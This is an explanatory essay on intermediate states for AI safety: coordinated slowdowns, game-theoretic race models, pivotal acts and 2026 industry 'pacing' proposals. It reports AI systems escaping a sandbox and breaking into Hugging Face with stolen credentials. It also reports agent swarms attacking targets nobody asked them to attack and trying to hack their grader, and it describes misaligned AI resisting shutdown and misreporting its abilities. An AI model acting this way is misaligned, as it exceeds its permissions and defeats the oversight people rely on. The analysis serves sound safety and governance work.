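# Stable intermediate states for AI development: coordinated slowdown, non-agentic AI policing, and brain emulation for alignment research

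## What an intermediate state is and what makes one stable

A stable intermediate state is a condition short of safe superintelligence that the world could reach and hold while researchers finish making superintelligence safe. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. One proposal is a coordinated slowdown, in which the main developers or governments all limit how fast AI becomes more capable. Another is to use non-agentic AI, which answers questions and makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, to watch for dangerous systems. Other proposals are meant to speed up the safety work by giving it to AI of limited ability or to emulated human brains, which are computer models detailed enough to think and behave as particular people do.

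All of them are motivated by fear of misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Because power helps with almost any aim, a capable system with the wrong aim may have reason to resist shutdown, misreport its abilities, escape from the computers that hold it or gather resources without permission. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who began the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* in 2025, uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which AIs that behave this way become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. This could happen without a single plot, since many AIs with different aims could fight and trade among themselves and still end up with all the power.

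Alignment research, the work of giving AI the aims its makers intend, may be slow. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that it may take decades to learn how to shape an advanced system's goals reliably, while AI capable of catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied the problem. Racing makes this worse, because a developer who fears falling behind has less time to notice signs of danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) adds that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure will not force them to solve it in time. He also thinks nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. The case for an intermediate state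 requires only that the pessimistic estimate be plausible.

### A frontier and a safety range

In March 2025, Carlsmith offered a simple model that places the power of AI systems on a single scale. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

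In Carlsmith's account, three factors decide whether that happens. Safety progress extends the range, for instance through better control over an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it could do if it misbehaved. Risk evaluation, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, locates the frontier and the edge of the range and forecasts where the next step will land. Capability restraint keeps the frontier from crossing the edge. It can come from one company's caution, limits on compute (the chips and processing that AI needs), mutual promises that the parties can verify, or government enforcement.

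In these terms, an intermediate state is a period when restraint holds the frontier back and safety progress moves the range outward. Two features of the model matter for judging proposals. Every developer has its own frontier and range, so one careful company does not make the world safe, and each developer may take extra risks for fear that another will gain an advantage. Capability also has many dimensions, as Carlsmith acknowledges, so a rule might let AI become much better at science but forbid it to act on its own.

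### Waystations, endgames and permanent abstention

Carlsmith uses "waystation" for any milestone, short of the final goal, at which a strategy can aim. A global pause on frontier AI is one. Enhanced human labour is another, whether it comes from biological changes, from devices or from brain emulation. A further waystation is safe use of AI below superintelligence, above all as an automated alignment researcher, though a narrow "scientist AI" might instead help to develop brain emulation, and other AI might help governments to negotiate and monitor a pause. Carlsmith's remaining examples are:

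- formal proof that an AI system has certain safety properties
- a large advance in seeing how AI systems work inside
- a powerful global coalition that takes safety seriously
- a standoff in which rivals sabotage each other's AI projects, or threaten to
- a moratorium on particular kinds of AI, such as autonomous general agents
- far better understanding and forecasting of the risks

Many of these waystations shorten the safety work but are not intermediate states, because they don't hold back the frontier. A method for proving an AI safe does not stop a developer who declines to use it, and an emulated researcher does not restrain anyone. The pause, the moratorium and the sabotage standoff do hold the frontier back while the safety work continues. Strategies therefore tend to combine the two kinds, and Carlsmith notes that brain emulation might take so long to develop that it would need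 a pause first.

An intermediate state can be much more fragile than an endgame. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines an endgame as a condition in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. The group wants an endgame to have an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and to keep people's options open throughout. The same institution may serve as either an endgame or an intermediate state. An indefinite moratorium is one of the endgames that Convergence Analysis considers, whereas a moratorium that ends once the safety work is complete is an intermediate state.

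Permanent abstention means never building superintelligent agents. Carlsmith classes this as "avoiding" the alignment problem, and calls the result "costly non-failure" if people also give up the main benefits of superintelligence. He would accept that outcome if necessary. He notes that the world is already avoiding the problem, because nobody has built such agents. But nothing keeps it that way, so the current situation is not a stable state.

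### Four questions

Four questions help to decide whether a proposed state would do its job.

1. Does it block every route to misaligned advanced AI? Limits on large data centres may miss a covert project, a stolen model, or a new method that reaches the same ability with less compute.
2. Does anyone gain by leaving it? A party that expects to profit from breaking an agreement will be tempted to, and the agreement then survives only if the others can catch the breach and respond before it pays off.
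3. Does it last longer than the safety work takes?
4. Does it lead somewhere better? Carlsmith expects a good waystation to make clear why the path becomes much easier afterwards. A pause that ends with no better understanding of AI, and with more chips waiting, has only moved the danger to a later date.

To illustrate the third question, suppose a slowdown holds for five years and then collapses. If the remaining safety work takes three years, the slowdown succeeds. If the work takes eight, the slowdown fails, and development resumes with three years of work undone. Judging whether a slowdown is stable therefore requires some view of how hard alignment is. In the eight-year case, a longer slowdown or faster work could prevent failure. Researchers working at twice the speed would finish the eight years of work in four.

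In practice nobody will know either number beforehand. An arrangement with a constant 10% yearly chance of collapse has a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 43% chance of lasting eight. Over longer periods, even small yearly risks add up to intolerable ones. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in the Convergence Analysis series, gives the example of an endgame with a 1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe, which comes to about 63% over a century. An intermediate state can carry a yearly risk that would be too high for an endgame, if the state is short.

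### From the order of technologies to a stable period

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), doubted that anyone could wholly prevent a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom instead proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences come first, which he called differential technological development.

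Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early in that order, before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would hardly help with the dangers of superintelligence. His main exception was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it matters that superintelligence comes from uploaded human minds, since nanotechnology would greatly help with uploading. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was more cautious about AI, although Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a later shift towards careful acceleration.

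MIRI (2017) made the idea of an intermediate state more specific, in a strategy that reasons backwards from a good long-run future. In this strategy, humanity needs a "stable period" to improve its judgment and solve alignment fully, so that it doesn't lock in mistakes. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities) could cause an existential catastrophe. Ending it requires some risk-reducing technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other suitable technology. The most likely route was therefore to build a "minimal aligned AGI" that could carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks and little else. Its developers would need tight security, a detailed understanding of how the system solved problems, and a lead long enough to spend time on safety. MIRI believed that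 no existing project met all of the strategy's conditions.

A few readers misunderstood the plan, so Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that it described the most likely course of events if things went well and did not propose that MIRI build AGI. "Minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, and the effort on alignment was to be as great as possible. Even so, the plan begins with a very hard step, because somebody must align a powerful AI during the race to gain the time to solve alignment properly. MIRI (2025) now wants an international stop to the race, and its leaders would have enhanced humans work on alignment afterwards.

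### The dispute over decisive acts

The 2017 plan is one of the strategies that rely on a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to put humanity on a safe course. The usual example is an AGI project using its system to shut down all the others. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) sets out the reasoning in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Unsafe AGI could cause extinction, and if the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. On this reasoning, the first group should destroy the others' hardware.

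Critch broadly accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. He argues that a lab on its way to AGI will develop surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders to win their help with regulation. He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it, because rival labs race harder and fear for their physical safety, while the lab's own team grows distrustful and feels pressure to use its power hastily. Critch thinks humanity should have some means of disabling runaway AI hardware, but that AI developers are the wrong people to plan its use. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he proposes that many institutions bring about the change through many separate acts.

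Christiano objects on similar grounds. He argues that anyone with enough hard power to restrict computers worldwide could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see this power as a threat to their existence. He expects aligned AI to lower the risk in less dramatic ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up the opportunities for growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit.

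A commenter on Critch's essay replied that defenders of pivotal acts commit no fallacy but are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues that general doubts about heroic interventions are a poor guide to a technology without precedent. Christiano concedes part of this. He thinks a policy of not building powerful AI would be very difficult, and notes that similar coordination has often failed when the temptation was weaker.

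The disagreement is largely about whether evidence can persuade governments to act before the danger arrives, and argument alone will not settle that. The critics have the stronger case on stability. A halt that one lab imposes by force gives every state a reason to break it. If the lab is too powerful for anyone to break the halt, the world has exchanged the risk of misaligned AI for unchecked rule by whoever controls the lab.

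### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher sort the possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios and rate the risk of four kinds of catastrophe in each. One kind, "lock-in", is a lasting bad order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What it needs in order to hold | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Global agreement, monitoring and enforcement | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
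| US National Project | A lasting US lead, no theft or sabotage, and aligned AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | No credible account known to the authors | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals who can see and disable each other's projects in time | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and both favour a halt. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would rate the National Project, in which the US government races to superintelligence and then controls AI development everywhere, as much less likely to end in loss of control. But this scenario is still a race, so it offers no interval for safety work unless the project changes course. Light-Touch, in which private companies develop AI under little regulation, offers none either, and Barnett and Scher expect it to end once AI matters enough to national security.

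That leaves two candidates for an intermediate state, the Off Switch and the Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI worldwide, which Barnett and Scher want governments to build before they agree on whether to use it. A Halt could then begin with an emergency response to some immediate danger, continue as a pause of months to years, and become a moratorium that might last decades. The United States might start alone, but a purely American halt would not last because other countries would eventually catch up. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the Halt's drawbacks. They mostly leave how development might resume to be decided later, though they mention a joint scientific project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one possibility.

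Threat of Sabotage needs less cooperation, because each great power holds the others back by threatening to disrupt their AI projects. It depends on security that is strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt the projects. This balance is possible for now because large training runs use many thousands of chips. Barnett and Scher suspect that maintaining it would take so much mutual monitoring that the standoff would come to resemble the Off Switch.

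## Whether rivals have reason to slow down together

A slowdown among rivals is much easier to keep if each prefers to stay in it as long as the others do. Critics of a pause usually assume that a company or country gains by continuing regardless of what its rivals do, and argue that an agreement will therefore fail unless someone can punish those who break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that assumption is true.

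### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gains by betraying the other, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A nuclear arms race can have this form, since a country may want the weapons whether or not its rival has them.

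In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if he expects the other to help, and a rabbit otherwise. Both hunting the stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. Cooperation in this game needs no penalty for cheating, but each hunter has to be confident that the other will hunt the stag.

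*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't show that racing is still the best choice for a state that takes extinction seriously. It may still describe how a defence ministry thinks, since defeat by a rival looks more immediate than misalignment.

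In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, if they hold, a race increases the risks of great-power war and loss of control. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

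### A worked example

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the point with two countries. One believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what each country would have imposed.

Suppose a country values extinction at 0 and its own victory at 1. Rushing while the rival waits is then worth 0.5. If both wait, they survive with probability 0.9, so waiting is better when the shared outcome is worth more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A country can therefore prefer to wait even if it values its own victory considerably more than a shared future.

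That calculation assumes the rival will be patient. Suppose the shared outcome is worth 0.8, a victory for the rival is worth 0.25, and the country expects to win if both rush.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the rival waits with probability q, waiting is worth 0.72q + 0.10(1 − q). This exceeds 0.5, the value of rushing, only when q is above about 0.65, so a country that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to wait should still rush. The threshold falls to about 0.48 in a close race, where each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush, because rushing against a rushing rival is then worth only 0.3.

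With other values, the close race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared outcome is worth 0.5, each country gets 0.45 when both wait and 0.3 when both rush, but a country that rushes alone gets 0.5, so each country rushes. Carlsmith also notes a more hopeful case, in which a second country's rushing adds so much risk that waiting is best even against a rival who rushes.

### Where one game turns into the other

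Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, derive a general dividing line. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

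(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain, before counting the risk, by accelerating alone. If winning is worth 1, coming second is worth 0.2 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.24, and any larger shared cost makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Despite the report's title, then, its model yields a prisoner's dilemma only when the prize is large compared with the danger.

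*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely alignment failure must be before building superintelligence is a bad bet when no rival is building it. Let W be the gain from winning and D the loss from catastrophe, both compared with nobody building it. Building alone is a bad bet once the probability of failure exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad. The formula omits the harm from losing the race because that harm matters only if the rival builds.

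Some people in the race give estimates on the stag-hunt side of that line. According to the post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) reports that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The speakers gave up nothing by making these remarks, and a leader's private payoffs may differ from what the remarks suggest. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that an ageing leader might see fast superintelligence as the only chance of escaping death, which would make W enormous.

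The race looks like a stag hunt for a rival who puts the risk of extinction at about 10% and regards extinction as far worse than sharing the future. It is a prisoner's dilemma for one who thinks the risk is small or the prize for winning is vast. A rival of the first kind may well face one of the second.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that builds superintelligence after pausing does so safely, while a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which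 can be greater than 1.

The more capable state is more likely to win, but a state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds. How far skill and speed settle the result depends on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. A state prefers to pause, given that its rival pauses, when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1

where s is the safety of racing, here 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even while its rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values:

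| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Cost C above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost C above which it pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, losing safely is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1. Below a cost of 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, called Trust. Above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance. A smaller prize or a less certain race lowers both thresholds.

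The remaining case, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W and σ as in the top row. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and so has less to gain from racing. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

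Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model. The states in it move only once, agree on C, act as single decision-makers and have no third option, such as developing more carefully. The race also ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser might later build its own superintelligence.

The model also assumes that pausing removes the whole risk. If a pause left a 10% chance of catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's example, and nothing else in the model changed, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to about 6. The case for a moratorium therefore depends heavily on how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

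Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes as evidence that governments are moving in the right direction. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of defeat by a rival.

### Races that unfold over time

Real developers can change speed as they watch one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this with two firms and a safety threshold that advances at a constant rate. The setup resembles Carlsmith's frontier and safety range. Each firm can pause, race or choose any speed in between. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

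Whether firms race or slow down depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a shared safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between these values, both are possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of the top development speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The model's firms care only about profit, so their restraint does not depend on conscience or regulation.

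Players who consider only one round at a time can miss the reason for restraint. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development scores more in every round, whatever the other player does, but it also adds to a risk of losing everything. Before accounting for that risk, two unsafe players expect 68 points over the whole game, against 59 for two safe players. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, the safe pair has the higher expected score. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

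### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest of these models, in which any number of teams compete. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and causes a disaster with a probability equal to the safety it gave up. A team's enmity is how much it minds a rival's success, from not at all to as much as it would mind a disaster.

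When enmity is at its maximum and differences in capability matter as much as differences in safety, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 67% and 83% if teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. Halving the enmity when no team knows any capabilities eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. Extra teams usually increase the risk. They reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

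Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, however, conclude that openness about unreleased AI helps firms hold back. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. When firms can respond, one that cheats can build a lead by hiding its AI until its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of risk firms keep to a safe pace only if progress is revealed quickly. Publishing how close the race is may therefore do harm unless the parties can also detect a breach and respond to it.

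Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed and runs a greater risk. Beyond a certain number of firms, each races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out as much as one still racing, so it may as well try to win.

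Trust is also harder to sustain with more rivals. If one defector is enough to spoil a slowdown, the country in the worked example needs to be about 65% confident that all its rivals will wait. With five rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 92% likely to wait. This is a serious problem for an agreement that has to cover many states, but less so if two or three control most of the necessary resources. Good information would help here too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms which can see each other stop, and know each other to be rational, all stop by a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms.

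### Players who deny the risk or overrate their own safety

A player who does not believe in the danger is the hardest case. A country that thinks it has a 1% chance of causing extinction values rushing at 0.99, which is more than it values any shared outcome in the example. Carlsmith points out that such a country is in neither of the two games, because it would not want even a guaranteed mutual slowdown.

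Its attitude also affects rivals who do believe in the danger. If the country in the example thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival denies the risk, it cannot be more than 60% confident that the rival will wait, so it rushes. The rival may reason the same way. *Racing to Ruin* models this formally, with each firm suspecting that the other may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When it is high, two rational firms will almost certainly not race forever. Carlsmith warns that announcing in advance that a rival will act in bad faith can help cause it to do so.

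Overconfidence is harder to spot, since an overconfident player can sincerely say that superintelligence is dangerous. If a mutual wait is worth 0.72, a country that puts its own risk below 28% will rush even if it is certain its rival will wait. If the true risk is 50%, it has made a bad bet while believing it acted responsibly. Two rivals can make this mistake at once, each thinking the world is safer if it wins. In a larger field, the developer that most underestimates its own risk is likely to set the pace. Self-interest therefore supports a slowdown only among parties who broadly agree about the danger, including the danger from their own projects.

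### What changes the game

Evidence of danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by making players expect more harm from racing. The evidence has to reach both sides, and each has to know that the other accepts it. Abraham and colleagues therefore make a shared assessment of the risk a condition of cooperation between the United States and China. An outside check on a developer's safety claims would also help reduce overconfidence, which a general warning about AI does not address.

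Verification, such as inspections or chip tracking, can increase trust between rivals. In the worked example, raising a country's confidence in its rival from 50% to 70% is enough to make waiting the better choice, even though neither side's preferences change. Verification can also make a penalty credible. But faster detection isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* shows that at intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement can give each firm reason to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. This destroys an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores it.

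Side payments suit the case where a cautious leader faces a laggard with little to lose. In the Subversion example above, with C set at 2, if the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard gains about 0.09 and the leader loses about 0.37. If the two can trade benefits on that scale, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than if the laggard races. The payment could be money, access to safe AI or a guaranteed share in what superintelligence later produces, and the leader would have to be able to withhold it if the laggard resumed racing. Sanctions can also influence the laggard's choice by making racing less attractive, but Carlsmith notes that heavier reliance on coercion raises the risk of war.

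## Slowing down by company decision

A company can slow its own work at any time, without the government action that sanctions require. In 2026 the leading American AI companies began to do this. They called it "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. They have used or proposed five methods.

| Method | What it limits | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead on safety | Release or further development by the company in front | The company itself | The company resumes, or a rival overtakes it |
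| Delaying a training run | The start of one new model | The company itself | The company starts the run |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to help build the next | The company, or an agency if the law requires the wait | The days run out, or the company drops the rule |
| Shared capability threshold | How capable any participant's models may become | Participants, by comparing agreed measurements | Participants reach a safety milestone, or one of them quits |
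| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but they can check the other four | Outsiders working inside the company | The company withdraws their access, unless the law forbids it |

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier of AI development only by the length of its lead, because a rival then passes it and sets the frontier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the gap between US companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably used up much of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the technology blog Tech Trenches.

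### The Hugging Face incident and the first plans

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the servers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

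Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories at last count, including Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down themselves. Players in a stag hunt need common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for helping to create it.

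OpenAI went further in August, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI later said that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that month, that this had hurt its competitive position, and that it often did not know whether other labs followed comparable standards (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). By late November OpenAI nevertheless had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

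Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for pacing. One was the Hugging Face attack, and the other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

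1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two steps depend on rivals and governments. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Mint notes in *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

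### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Working inside the company matters because much of what pacing is meant to slow happens before release. An outsider who tests only released models cannot see whether an unreleased model is writing code for its successor.

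In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, and estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders had no comparable estimate before this assessment.

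Evaluators have had less access than promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic and OpenAI's commitment excellent but reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators also have no power to stop anything a company does. They can report that a company has broken its own rule, but the consequences then depend on the company, its customers and the government.

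### A limit based on perplexity

A shared limit needs a measure that every company can apply. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. To score a model, developers take text it has not seen and look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

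log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and a lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

OpenAI's models have been approaching that value on text from the company's internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He proposes that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the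 reasoning a model writes out as it works. He did not name a first limit or a starting date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

A perplexity score may register gains from more efficient methods, which a limit on compute does not. But the score has large gaps, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later training and letting the model reason at length can each make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although almost three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's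 progress up to late 2025. This is a strong reason to put the "other measurements" at the centre of any agreement.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently, test on different material, and so far each measure their own models. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which could be compared directly with OpenAI's only because Microsoft divides text the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may keep Anthropic from publishing its scores until at least 14 December, because the company has just sold shares to the public.

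### Delays and waiting periods

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

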